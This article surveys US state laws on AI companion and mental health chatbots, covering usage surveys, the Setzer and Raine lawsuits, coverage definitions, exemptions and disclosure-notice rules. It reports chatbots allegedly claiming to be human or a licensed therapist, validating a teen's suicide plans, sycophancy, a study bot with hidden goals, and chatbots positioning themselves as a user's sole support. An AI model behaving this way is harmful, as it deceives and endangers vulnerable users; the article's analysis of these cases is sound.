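# Laws on AI Companions and AI Mental Health Chatbots

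## What companion and therapy chatbots are, and why legislatures acted

A companion chatbot is an AI system that holds human-like conversation and can sustain a relationship with a user over many sessions. Replika and Character.AI are the best-known examples. Like ChatGPT, both run on large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text to produce a fitting next reply. Before 2025, US states had passed almost no laws on such products. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) lists twelve states with laws on companion chatbots by 1 September 2026, and at least eight with laws on chatbots for mental health. Rhode Island has both. Nine of the twelve companion laws do not take effect until 2027.

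### Three kinds of product

Companies market companion apps as a source of companionship. Replika users name an avatar, choose a relationship with it, such as friend or romantic partner, and can talk to it by voice. The app launched in 2017 and had over 30 million users by August 2024, according to *Digital Companionship* (Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues, 2026). Character.AI instead offers a catalogue of characters, many of them fictional people or celebrities, and lets users write their own.

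People also use general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini for company and emotional support. Manoli and colleagues surveyed 202 people who spent more than three hours a week on either ChatGPT or Replika, and interviewed 30. Some ChatGPT users treated it as a confidant, and some Replika users had theirs help with writing. The researchers recruited heavy users, partly from online fan groups, so the study shows that the uses overlap but not how often they do. General-purpose products have by far the larger audience. Engadget's *Nearly one-third of teens use AI chatbots daily* reports a Pew Research Center survey in which 59% of US teenagers had used ChatGPT and 9% had used Character.AI.

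A mental health chatbot is one that its maker designs to treat or support mental health, or presents as able to do so. These chatbots can be hard to distinguish from ones offered for other purposes. For example, Character.AI's maker offered the app as entertainment, but one of its characters presented itself as a licensed therapist.

### How attachment arises

People grew fond of Tamagotchi pets, which could barely respond. A chatbot gives them much more to become attached to, starting with a persona, which is a name and manner that stay the same from one session to the next. According to the judge's summary in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida, 2025), the plaintiff said that Character.AI's characters stutter, write "Uhm", and show the dots of someone typing, and that many insisted they were real people when users asked.

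Persistent memory lets a chatbot recall earlier sessions, which gives its relationship with the user a history. This memory also worries parents. Garcia (2025), the plaintiff in that case, objected in Senate testimony to memory that "captures a psychiatric profile of our kids".

Developers train their models partly on people's ratings of replies, and people tend to rate agreement and warmth highly. This pushes models toward sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of truth or the user's interest. *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (Robb and Mann, 2025), a report for the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, called sycophancy a design feature of AI companions, but it could as easily be an unintended by-product of training. The difference matters in court, where plaintiffs want to show that the developer chose it.

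Some chatbots also message users first, or end a reply with a personal question, to give them a reason to come back. New York's legislature included both memory and unsolicited prompts in its definition of an AI companion, while California's included neither, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* notes, so California's definition is slightly broader.

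Companion apps can combine all of these features. A general-purpose chatbot usually has no chosen persona, but it can have the memory and the training to be agreeable, and the users Manoli and colleagues studied valued its constant availability and endless patience. A mental health chatbot is also presented as an expert, which invites users to confide in it from the first message.

A companion persona may matter less than one would think, because general-purpose chatbots can take on a companion's role when a user offers it. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 such chatbots in 2,550 scripted conversations in September 2026, with no hidden instructions and no character to play. The simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts, then turned down every suggestion of outside help with lines such as "I'd rather keep talking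 to you". The chatbots that stopped suggesting outside help sooner more often presented themselves as the user's source of support (a rank correlation of −0.80 across the 17). No real person took part, so the experiment cannot show that anyone would have become attached.

### How many people use them this way

The best-known figure is that 72% of American teenagers have used an AI companion. It comes from Robb and Mann's representative survey of 1,060 people aged 13 to 17 in April and May 2025, in which 52% used companions at least a few times a month. Robb and Mann defined companions for respondents as "digital friends or characters you can text or talk with whenever you want", gave Character.AI and Replika as examples, and added that using ChatGPT or Claude as a companion could count too. Robb later wondered whether some teenagers had confused companions with ordinary chatbots, Education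 Week (2025) reported, though he thought the true number was still large.

The doubt seems well founded, because the same survey also produced much smaller figures. When asked how they used or viewed AI companions, 12% of the teenagers chose emotional or mental health support, 9% a friend or best friend, and 8% romantic or flirtatious interactions. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) also reports that 12% of teenagers had used chatbots to "get emotional support or advice", and that 16% had used them for casual conversation. Pew surveyed 1,458 teenagers for that report between 25 September and 9 October 2025.

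Other wordings of the survey question give higher figures. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026) reports that 19.2% of 1,009 people aged 12 to 21 surveyed in November 2025 had sought "mental health advice" from a chatbot. Of those, 91.7% found the advice at least somewhat helpful, and most had told nobody, so a parent or doctor who doesn't ask will usually not find out. An earlier survey by McBain's group put the share seeking advice from chatbots at just over one in eight, according to Psychiatric News' *More than one in eight U.S. youth use AI chatbots*.

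Of the recent surveys, Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) asked the broadest question and reported the highest figure. It surveyed 1,204 children aged 9 to 17 between 18 and 26 March 2026. Among those who used AI, 37% had used it for "discussing your feelings or personal problems", or roughly a third of all children that age. Only 5% would take such a problem to a chatbot before a person, compared with 14% of children who often felt lonely.

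Adults report less of this. Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) reports that 10% of US adults surveyed from 17 to 23 February 2026 said they ever used chatbots "for emotional support or advice", and 4% "for companionship". Among adults under 30, the shares were 20% and 7%, according to Pew's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026).

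*Barriers to understanding how many people use AI for mental health support* (Bodner, Lim and colleagues, 2026) found reports that anywhere from 3% to 70% of AI users use it for this purpose. Its own estimate was 27%, but it acknowledged that the sources behind that figure do not share a definition.

*Defining mental health use of AI* (2026), an epocrates synopsis for clinicians, describes a study published in *JAMA Network Open* on 24 August 2026 that measured how much estimates of mental health use depend on the definition. McBain's group had a language model classify 620,699 public ChatGPT conversations. Under a strict definition, which required an identifiable real person seeking help with a psychological problem, 0.21% of conversations qualified. A loose definition that counted any mental health content included 4.90%, about 23 times as many.

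The higher figure, 4.90%, is unreliable. When checked against human coders, the classifier had a specificity of 95%, so it wrongly flagged about one in twenty conversations that were not about mental health. If that error rate held across the whole collection, false alarms could account for most of the 4.90%. The collection also includes only conversations that users agreed to make public, which probably leaves out the most private ones. The share of conversations also differs from the share of people. If someone asks for homework help a hundred times and talks about despair once, only about 1% of their conversations are about despair, but they still count as one person who has discussed it. The share of people matters more to a legislature deciding whether to act, and surveys put it between one in eight and one in three minors, depending on the question.

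### Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine

The deaths of two teenagers moved legislators more than statistics did. Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he began using Character.AI in April 2023. The fullest court account of his case is the May 2025 order on the defendants' motions to dismiss. At that stage the judge must take the plaintiff's allegations as true, so the account that follows is his mother Megan Garcia's version.

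Setzer talked to several characters, including the supposed therapist, but mostly to ones modelled on *Game of Thrones*. The exchanges became romantic and sexual, and one character asked him to stay faithful to it. The complaint alleges that he was addicted within a couple of months. He withdrew to his room, quit the basketball team, and wrote in a journal that he could not go a day without the character. A therapist who did not know about the app diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder, and suspected that social media was contributing. His parents took his phone away in February 2024. He found it days later, exchanged last messages with the character, and died by suicide.

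Futurism reported that Garcia sued Character.AI, its two founders and Google that October. The defendants mainly argued that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output, which the judge declined to accept at that early stage. The parties later settled, so no jury weighed the evidence. The sequence of events fits Garcia's account, but it would also fit a boy who was already becoming unwell and went looking for company. The judge ruled on the assumption that the complaint was true, so the order doesn't establish which explanation is correct.

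Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, used ChatGPT, which was not marketed to him as a companion. He died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI on 26 August (Arshad, 2025, *Lawyers for parents who claim ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself*). They say he first used the chatbot for homework and later discussed his private life with it, and they allege that it went on to validate his plans to die. In their complaint, they say OpenAI's own monitoring flagged more than 200 mentions of suicide by their son. They blame "deliberate design choices" (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*) and accuse ChatGPT of "drawing him away from his real-life support system" (Los Angeles Times, 2025).

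OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. In a filing that November, covered in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company said the chatbot had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described suicidal thoughts that began years before he first used it. The company also alleged that the product had been misused, according to LexisNexis. On its website, OpenAI said the complaint quoted selectively from chats that needed more context.

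The two sides' numbers are compatible, because a chatbot can recommend help a hundred times and continue the conversation each time. Most of the models that Nepal and colleagues tested offered to keep talking after a refusal, in over 80% of their replies. The parties dispute whether continuing the conversation kept Raine from other people or merely failed to direct him to them.

### From the hearings to the statutes

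Parents in these and similar cases testified before state legislatures and the US Senate. The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, cites their testimony as one reason for the scrutiny that followed. Several duties in the new laws closely match the allegations. Garcia alleged that characters claimed to be human, and all twelve companion laws require an AI disclosure, a notice that the user is talking to a machine. They also all require a crisis protocol, a procedure for detecting and responding to talk of suicide.

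Legislators also had evidence in the chatbots' favor. The Forum cites a Stanford study in which 3% of young adults using a companion chatbot credited it with halting their suicidal thoughts, at least temporarily. This finding is self-reported and lacks a comparison group, but much of the case against the products also rests on individual stories. The public leans toward the critics. In Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (2026), a June 2026 survey, 39% of adults said chatbots do more to hurt than help people who use them for loneliness, and 19% said the reverse.

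The two lawsuits don't explain all of this legislation. Utah, New York, Nevada and Illinois all legislated before the Raines sued, and three of those four laws deal with therapy, which neither boy's chatbot was built for. California's law, in October 2025, was the first with protections specific to minors. States passed laws faster in 2026. By mid-year, MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) listed eleven states with companion laws, including New York and California, and Hawaii's bill awaited the governor's signature. Delaware, Maine, Tennessee, Rhode Island and Vermont have also followed Utah, Nevada and Illinois in passing laws on mental health chatbots.

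The table gives the main enactments, with the state laws as they stood on 1 September 2026.

| Date | Jurisdiction | Subject | In force in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Utah | Mental health chatbots | Yes |
| May 2025 | New York | Companion chatbots | Yes |
| June 2025 | Nevada | AI in mental health care | Yes |
| August 2025 | Illinois | AI in therapy | Yes |
| October 2025 | California (SB 243) | Companion chatbots | Yes, since January 2026 |
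| December 2025 (draft) | China | Human-like AI services | See "National rules outside the United States" |
| 2026 | Hawaii | Companion chatbots | Yes |
| 2026 | Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island, Washington | Companion chatbots | No, from 2027 |

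## Which chatbots the US laws cover

The twelve state companion laws define "companion" in different ways. A product like Replika fits all the definitions discussed here. General-purpose chatbots and ordinary business tools that run on the same language models are harder to classify. Only the laws of New York (2025), California and Hawaii are in force in December 2026, and most of the broader definitions take effect in 2027.

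### Capable of companionship, or designed for it

The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), usually called SB 243, covers an AI system that gives "adaptive, human-like responses" and "is capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by "being able to sustain a relationship across multiple interactions". The system doesn't have to be built for that purpose. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026), a law firm's commentary, concludes that a chatbot qualifies if it can recall past interactions and can meet social needs when a user prompts it to, so the law probably covers some general-purpose chatbots. California kept the same definition in a second statute, SB 1119, also called Adam's Law. It was signed in September 2026, and most of its duties start in July 2027.

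Washington's law, in force from January 2027, uses nearly the same words as California's but leaves out "social needs". Gluck (2026), in *Comparison of Chatbot Laws*, considers California's version slightly wider. The wording supports this view, because California's law treats sustaining a relationship as one example of how a chatbot might meet social needs, while Washington's makes it a requirement for coverage.

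Under the New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2025), an AI companion is a system "designed to simulate a sustained human or human-like relationship" by remembering earlier sessions to personalize the conversation, asking unprompted questions about emotions, and keeping up a dialogue on personal matters. The law covers only chatbots that do all three. One that remembers a user's divorce and discusses it every night for months is not an AI companion if it never asks about emotions unprompted. It is less clear what counts as unprompted. Chatbots often end a sympathetic reply by asking how the user is coping, and a court would have to decide whether that goes "beyond a direct response to a user prompt". Oregon's definition, in force from January 2027, is almost identical to New York's.

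Lawyers disagree about how much the two approaches differ. Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws* (2025) treats the two states' laws as covering "substantially the same category of systems", and not ordinary task-based chatbots. The legislators may well have intended that, but it is hard to reconcile with the wording, since California requires neither the design nor the three features that New York does. Crowell & Moring's *California's Chatbot Bill May Impose Substantial Compliance Burdens on Many Companies* warns that SB 243 could cover website chatbots and virtual assistants with innocuous uses.

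### Simulating conversation

Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska define the chatbots their laws cover without reference to a relationship. Tobey and colleagues describe these five laws as covering any bot that "simulates human conversation and interaction". At least two of the laws are narrower. The Idaho Legislature's *Conversational AI Safety Act*, in force from July 2027, and the Colorado General Assembly's *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements* (2026) apply to publicly accessible software that "primarily simulates" conversation.

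Whether ChatGPT meets the Idaho act's definition depends on what it means to primarily simulate human conversation. If the phrase describes how software communicates, ChatGPT and nearly every other chatbot meet the definition. If it describes what software is for, ChatGPT's maker can argue that ChatGPT is mostly for writing, coding and looking things up. The Idaho Legislature's *Statement of Purpose* supports the second reading, because it paraphrases the definition as applications "designed primarily to simulate human conversation", but the word "designed" does not appear in the definition itself. The act also exempts software for developers, for businesses and for narrow topics, and it would hardly need these exemptions if the definition covered only companions. The first, broader reading therefore seems slightly better.

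The phrase "accessible to the general public" in Colorado's law could have raised a similar doubt about whether the law covers paid products. The Colorado Department of Law's August 2026 draft rules, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), would count subscription services as accessible and exclude internal workforce tools.

### New York's second law

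On 28 October 2026 New York's governor signed a much broader law, which prohibits certain chatbot features for minors and for anyone whose age the operator has not checked. The New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026) defines a "covered AI companion" as a generative AI system with a natural language interface that "provides ongoing, adaptive responses to user inputs". The definition expressly includes the AI companions described in the 2025 law, but a chatbot does not have to simulate a relationship to be covered.

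An earlier version of the bill used the term "advanced chatbot" but defined it in the same words. The Business Council (2026) opposed that version, objecting that the definition covered every generative AI tool with a text or voice interface. Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) found no ruling or regulation applying the law to a particular product, so whether it covers general-purpose chatbots has to be judged from the text alone. Under that text, the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, although Bot Mutiny also saw a news report giving 1 June. The 2025 law stays in force alongside it.

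### The exemptions

These definitions are wide, so which chatbots a law covers depends heavily on its exemptions. Tobey and colleagues found that only Hawaii, of the twelve states, had no exceptions for business or other narrow uses.

**Customer service.** This was the only exemption in the July 2025 version of SB 243, according to a California State Assembly analysis, and legislators added others before passage. The final law exempts bots "used only for" customer service, business operations, technical assistance and a few similar purposes. It does not specify whether this means the operator's intended use or the customer's actual use, which could differ if a shop offers its bot only for returns but a lonely customer talks to it every evening. Under Washington's law, a business bot loses its exemption if it sustains a relationship and produces replies likely to stir the user's emotions.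 New York's 2026 law is stricter. The operator must offer the bot solely for customer service, and the bot must be "unable to respond on topics outside of the specified purpose". Operators usually keep a language model on topic by instructing it, and users can sometimes get it to ignore those instructions, so it may be hard to prove that a bot is "unable" to discuss other topics.

**Workplace and productivity tools.** New York's 2025 law exempts systems that a business uses only internally and systems "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical assistance. The maker of a general-purpose chatbot could plausibly claim the second exemption, since a company controls its own marketing. In the 2026 law, legislators replaced it with an exemption for tools that serve only that purpose and cannot operate outside it. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) shows that Adam's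 Law instead exempts certain operators, namely employers that offer a chatbot only to their own personnel and colleges that offer one only for educational settings. This exemption covers only the duties Adam's Law adds, so SB 243 can still apply to a college.

**Features inside other software.** Idaho exempts a feature within another application "that is not a conversational AI service". The quoted words could describe the larger application, which would exempt a chatbot built into a social network, or the feature itself, in which case the exemption would have almost no effect. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Committee of Reference Amendment* proposed a similar exemption but did not extend it to features of social media platforms or anything designed to simulate emotional companionship.

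**Video games.** California exempts a game character only if its replies stay on the game and it "cannot discuss" mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct. Idaho requires that the character "does not discuss" mental health, self-harm or material harmful to minors, so one that could discuss such topics but never has might be exempt in Idaho but not in California. New York uses its 2025 definition again in a separate statute on social and gaming platforms, which takes effect in January 2027. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1539* shows that this statute adds an exception for characters that stay within the fiction and do not sustain dialogue about the user's real life.

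**Voice assistants.** California and Washington exempt a stand-alone smart speaker only if it does not sustain a relationship or produce replies likely to elicit emotion. Oregon exempts such speakers without that condition, according to Mayer Brown's *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026). A speaker that converses freely and remembers its user could therefore be a companion chatbot in Washington but not in Oregon. In Colorado, the House version of the General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1263* (2026) exempted only assistants that could not "maintain" dialogue about suicide or self-harm. The Senate committee changed "maintain" to "encourage", a much easier condition to meet, and the Senate amended the bill further before passing it.

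### Four products under four definitions

The table applies these rules to four invented products. The romance app remembers its users and asks unprompted how they feel. The general-purpose chatbot also remembers its users but waits for them to raise personal matters. The bank's service bot runs on a language model instructed to discuss only banking. The therapy app leads users through set exercises for anxiety, remembers their progress, asks about their mood each day and writes its own replies. Idaho represents the five states with conversation-based definitions, although their exemptions differ.

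| Product | California, SB 243 (in force) | New York, 2025 (in force) | Idaho (from July 2027) | New York, 2026 (from 2027) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romance app | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| General-purpose chatbot with memory | Probably | Probably not | Unclear | Very likely |
| Bank's service bot | No | No | No | Only if it can go off topic |
| Guided therapy app | Probably | Unclear | Unclear | Very likely |

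The state laws differ on whether they cover a general-purpose chatbot. California's law covers it because of what it can do, and the productivity exemption doesn't apply because people do not use it "only" for productivity. New York's 2025 law probably doesn't cover it because it doesn't ask unprompted emotional questions. If it began asking them, its maker could still claim the exemption for productivity tools. Whether Idaho's law covers it depends on the word "primarily".

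Whether California's law covers the therapy app depends on whether help with anxiety meets a "social need". One clue is that Adam's Law bars companion chatbots from trying to treat a child's health unless the chatbot "is designed for those purposes" and federal regulators oversee it as a medical device, so the legislature evidently thought a companion chatbot could be a treatment tool. The app meets the criteria of memory, unprompted questions and personal dialogue in New York's 2025 law, but it is debatable whether daily exercises simulate a human relationship. The statute's list of romantic, platonic and similar relationships is not exhaustive, so a therapist's relationship with a patient might count.

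In Idaho, the app's maker could claim the exemption for software limited to a "narrow and discrete topic", if anxiety counts as one. Colorado's House denied that exemption to any bot that could maintain a dialogue about suicidal thoughts, which a therapy app might well need to do. New York's 2026 law has no exemption for therapy. An app that only chose from prewritten replies would not be generative, so the law would cover it only if it met the 2025 description of an AI companion, which is not limited to generative AI. Separate state laws on mental health chatbots may apply either way (see "Restricting AI therapy").

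### Capability or purpose

The argument for a capability test is that it reflects how people use a product. Adam Raine's parents sued over ChatGPT, and the general-purpose chatbots that Nepal and colleagues tested could act as companions without a companion persona. A test based on purpose could miss the most widely used products. It would also let companies influence whether the law covers their products by how they market them. Character.AI's maker, for example, offered its app as entertainment.

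Supporters of a purpose test reply that capability hardly distinguishes products. The same language model can run a romance app and a tool for searching contracts, and with the right prompt either might provide some companionship. The Business Council complained that ordinary tools pose none of the harms that prompted the companion laws. A purpose test is also more predictable for operators, because a company knows what it designed and advertised but can't list everything a user might get a model to do.

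This second argument is weaker than it looks, because the capability laws already contain purpose tests, such as California's exemption for products "used only for customer service". A company there still has to work out what its product is for. The practical difference is how each law treats a product whose purpose is unclear. California's SB 243 covers a product with the required abilities unless it fits an exemption, while New York's 2025 law covers it only if someone shows that its maker designed it to simulate a relationship.

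A list of features, like the one in New York's 2025 law, looks like a compromise because an outsider can check for them by using the product. But New York's law covers only chatbots with all three features on its list, so an operator can avoid it by removing one. If operators removed unprompted emotional questions, users might be somewhat better off, but they would also lose the crisis protocol the law requires.

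The harm done by an overly broad definition depends on what the law requires of the chatbots it covers. A crisis referral is easy to add to a homework assistant and could matter a great deal to a student in crisis, which is a reason to use a capability test for duties of this kind. Limits on memory or on expressing opinions remove useful functions from ordinary tools, so there is more reason to confine them to products built for companionship. New York did the opposite, applying its notices and crisis protocol under the narrow 2025 definition and its feature bans under the broad 2026 one. The bans lift once an operator has established that a user is an adult, so the burden falls on minors and on adults who would rather not prove their age.

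## Telling users they are talking to a machine

All twelve companion laws require an AI disclosure, but they differ widely on when it must appear. Some require one notice at the start of a conversation, some require further notices as it continues, and some also forbid the chatbot to claim that it is human. As of December 2026, disclosure requirements are in force only in New York, California and Hawaii, and the strictest rules take effect in 2027.

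### Notices and denials

The New York State Senate's *§ 1702. Notifications* (2025) requires operators to tell every user at the beginning of an interaction that they are not communicating with a human, but operators need not do so more than once a day. The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026), which takes effect in January 2027, also requires a notice at the beginning of the interaction but has no once-a-day limit.

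California requires a notice only if a "reasonable person" would be misled into thinking the chatbot was human, according to LegiScan's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025). Oregon will apply a similar test from January 2027, according to Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026). The operator of an app advertised as an AI companion can fairly argue that no reasonable person would be misled, so an adult in California may never see a notice. Both states' laws require operators to tell minors regardless of this test. California's rule for minors applies only if the operator knows the user is a minor, while Oregon's also applies if the operator has reason to believe so.

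The repeat notices differ in content as well as timing. In New York and Washington, they only have to state that the chatbot is not human. California and Oregon also require a break reminder, but only for minors. New York's governor described the state's three-hourly notice as a way to "interrupt extended use" in an announcement carried by Flack Broadcasting (*Governor Hochul Announces Safeguards for AI Companions Operating in New York State*). However, the statute doesn't require the notice to mention time or rest.

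A ban on claiming to be human applies to the chatbot's own replies, not to a banner the operator adds. Washington requires operators to take "reasonable measures" to stop a chatbot from claiming to be human, "including when asked", or otherwise contradicting the notice. Tobey and colleagues found that only Washington protects users of all ages in this way, while several other states protect only minors. Washington's law has no exception for fiction, so if a user asks a character to play a human detective and the detective mentions being human, the operator would depend on a court reading "reasonable measures" generously.

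Neither SB 243 nor New York's notice section bans a chatbot from claiming to be human. In December 2026, an operator could show a New Yorker the required notice and then let a character insist in its next message that it is a real person, without breaching that section. Garcia alleged similar conduct by Character.AI. From July 2027, California will bar such claims to children, along with claims to be sentient, conscious or capable of emotion. "Restricting AI therapy" covers bans on posing as a licensed therapist.

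### How often the notice comes back

MultiState's mid-2026 survey sorted the states by how often users must see a repeat notice. Its entries for New York, California, Washington and Oregon match the text of those states' laws at the time.

| State | Adults | Minors | In force in December 2026? | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York (2025 law) | Every 3 hours | Every 3 hours | Yes | Statute |
| California (SB 243) | None | Every 3 hours, with break reminder | Yes | Statute |
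| California (Adam's Law) | None, if the operator determines ages | "Periodically" | No, from July 2027 | Statute |
| Washington | Every 3 hours | Every hour | No, from January 2027 | Statute |
| Oregon | None | Every 3 hours, with break reminder | No, from January 2027 | Statute for minors, MultiState for adults |
| Connecticut | Every 3 hours | Every hour | No, from 2027 | MultiState |
| Colorado, Georgia, Iowa, Rhode Island | Every 3 hours | Every 3 hours | No, from 2027 | MultiState |
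| Idaho, Nebraska | None | Every 3 hours | No, from 2027 | MultiState |

The survey gives no interval for Hawaii, and its one-line entry for Colorado may omit some of the options open to operators. As introduced, the Colorado General Assembly's *HB26-1263* let an operator satisfy the duty to minors in any of three ways: displaying a permanent visible disclaimer, giving notices at the start and every three hours, or answering truthfully when a user asked. MultiState doesn't mention whether those options survived. If they did, an operator in Colorado could display a permanent label and never send a repeat notice.

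California's rules will change twice in 2027. Adam's Law deletes SB 243's duties toward known minors, according to the legislative digest on CalMatters (2026). The text in GovBuddy sets no delayed date for the deletion, and most California statutes take effect on 1 January after the governor signs them. The replacement duties start on 1 July. From January through June, California would apparently require no repeat notices for anyone. This looks like an oversight, and few operators are likely to remove a working feature for six months, but a parent whose child received no reminder in March 2027 would have trouble identifying a duty the operator had broken.

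From July, the operator must reinforce the notice "periodically during extended interactions" with a child, but the law doesn't specify how often. An operator that chooses not to determine its users' ages must give everyone the children's protections, so some adults in California will see repeat notices too.

The drafting history suggests that legislators bargained over the intervals. An earlier version of California's bill, summarized in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 243*, required a notice to all users at the start and every three hours. The final law kept the three-hour interval but only for known minors. The Oregon Legislature's *SB 1546* first proposed hourly reminders for minors, but the *Enrolled Senate Bill 1546* requires them every three hours. Washington broadened its requirement. An earlier text from the Washington State Legislature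 required notices only where a reasonable person would be misled, while the final act requires them for everyone. The act's findings describe the risks of companion chatbots but don't explain why the interval should be one hour or three. China's draft rules set a two-hour interval, and the EU has a general transparency duty (see "National rules outside the United States").

### Five hours in four states

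Suppose an adult and a 15-year-old each talk to a companion app for five hours without a break. This is each user's first session of the day, the app clearly presents itself as AI, and the operator knows both users' ages and does only what the law requires.

| State | Notices to the adult | Notices to the 15-year-old |
|---|---|---|
| New York | 2 (start, hour 3) | 2 (start, hour 3) |
| California, under SB 243 | 0 | 2 (AI disclosure, hour 3) |
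| Oregon, from January 2027 | 0 | 2 (AI disclosure, hour 3) |
| Washington, from January 2027 | 2 (start, hour 3) | 5 (start, hours 1, 2, 3 and 4) |

The adults in California and Oregon would each get one notice if the app could mislead a reasonable person. From July 2027, California's default settings would not allow the teenager's session. Because those settings end a child's session after one hour and allow two hours a day unless a parent changes them, the interval between reminders would be nearly irrelevant.

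If the same five hours were split into ten half-hour chats, the New York adult would get one notice, because the operator has to give the opening notice only once a day. The Washington adult would get ten, if each chat counts as a new interaction. No three-hour notice would be due anywhere unless the three hours keep running between chats. SB 243 doesn't define the "continuing" interactions to which its reminder applies.

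Most companion chats may well be short. Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026), in *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, had 22 adults talk to a companion chatbot for a month and logged about 75 hours of conversation over roughly 192 sessions, an average of 23 minutes each. Study participants may talk less than people who sought out a companion themselves. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes interviews with 14 Replika users whose sessions ran from minutes to hours, some of whom kept the app open while they worked. Still, a three-hour reminder reaches only people in very long sessions. Legislators may worry about those people most, but someone who depends on a companion and talks to it for twenty minutes every night would never see the reminder.

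### Whether attached users are confused

Legislators have given two reasons for the notices. Washington legislators warn in their findings that companion chatbots may "blur the distinction between human and artificial interaction" for minors, and that this could lead to emotional dependency. On this view, the notice corrects a user's false or uncertain belief about what they are talking to. Alex Bores, a New York lawmaker, argued in Gothamist's *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots* that users know they are talking to an AI but start to treat it as human anyway, and that a reminder "interrupts that process".

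The first reason fits most attached adults poorly. The heavy users whom Manoli and colleagues studied formed deep attachments while denying that their chatbots had "real" human qualities such as sentience. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* also reports a study in which Replika users said they felt closer to their companion than to anyone in their lives except a close family member. ChatGPT users ranked the chatbot below all their human relationships. The researchers called Replika an AI companion and listed it beside friends and colleagues, so probably few of its users in the study mistook it for a person.

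Some companion apps do make it unclear whether the user is talking to a person. *Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) examined five popular companion apps by working through each one's screens and features. One of them, Linky, blurs the line between AI companions and a human dating app, with many apparent humans messaging the user unprompted. A notice there tells users something they might not know. The finding about adults also may not apply to children. Manoli's participants had average ages of 32 and 39, and Yun's were all adults, while most of the stricter duties protect minors.

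The sense that a chatbot acts for itself may matter more than the mistaken belief that it is human. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) followed users over time and linked this sense, called perceived agency, to attachment through a feeling of social contact and greater engagement. The estimated indirect effect was 0.27 at the start and as high as 0.45 later, with confidence intervals that excluded zero. These are statistical associations, so attachment could also make a chatbot seem to have a will of its own. A user can know that a chatbot is software and still feel, as one of Yun's participants put it, that "it has a mind of its own". Telling users that it is "not human" doesn't contradict that feeling. California's coming ban on telling children that a chatbot is conscious or capable of emotion addresses the feeling more directly.

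### What reminders do to people

None of these studies randomly assigned users to receive or not receive notices every three hours, every hour or at any other interval. They therefore don't measure how much the notices required by statute affect attachment, time spent or distress.

The closest randomized evidence is about companion chatbots themselves. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned people to use either a companion chatbot or word games, and asked them four weeks after the study whether they had continued. Of the 65 people who answered in each group, 14 chatbot users (22%) and 40 word-game players (62%) had continued. Only six people were still using the chatbot by then. Most people given a companion chatbot did not form a habit, which suggests that a notice sent to every user goes mainly to people who would never have become dependent.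 However, the participants had not chosen to use a companion, so the trial provides little evidence about the minority who seek one out.

Yun and colleagues came closer to testing disclosure with a chatbot called Day, which had a hidden goal for each conversation. The researchers revealed these goals to participants in interviews at the end of the month. Some participants felt empowered, while others became disenchanted and felt manipulated. Participants already knew that Day was a machine, but they hadn't known about its strategies until the interviews. The study had 22 participants and no comparison group, so it shows only that some users can react badly to this kind of disclosure. The researchers recommended "transparency-on-demand", which lets users find out what a chatbot is doing whenever they ask.

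### The argument that reminders hurt

The strongest critics of the notices are two public health and media researchers, Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who published an opinion paper in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in February 2026. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarizes their argument that people in relationships with chatbots already know they are talking to a machine and become attached anyway. Knowing may even strengthen the attachment, because people confide in a machine that won't judge or gossip, and confiding makes them feel closer to it. A reminder could then make an isolated person feel worse by drawing attention to the fact that their one source of support isn't a person. In the most extreme cases, they suggest, it could contribute to suicidal thoughts. The university's article supports this last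 claim with the death of one young person, but doesn't report that a reminder played any part in it.

A good reply to the critics starts from their own premises. If users already know that the chatbot is a machine, a notice can hurt them only by bringing to mind something they had set aside, which is the interruption Bores hoped for. A reminder strong enough to sadden someone might also loosen the attachment, and one too weak to loosen it would probably cause little sadness. This reply isn't conclusive, since people can feel worse about a relationship and cling to it harder, but it does mean that the critics' prediction needs testing as much as the legislators' does. Michigan State University (2026) reports that both researchers want studies of how reminders affect dependence and how best to word them.

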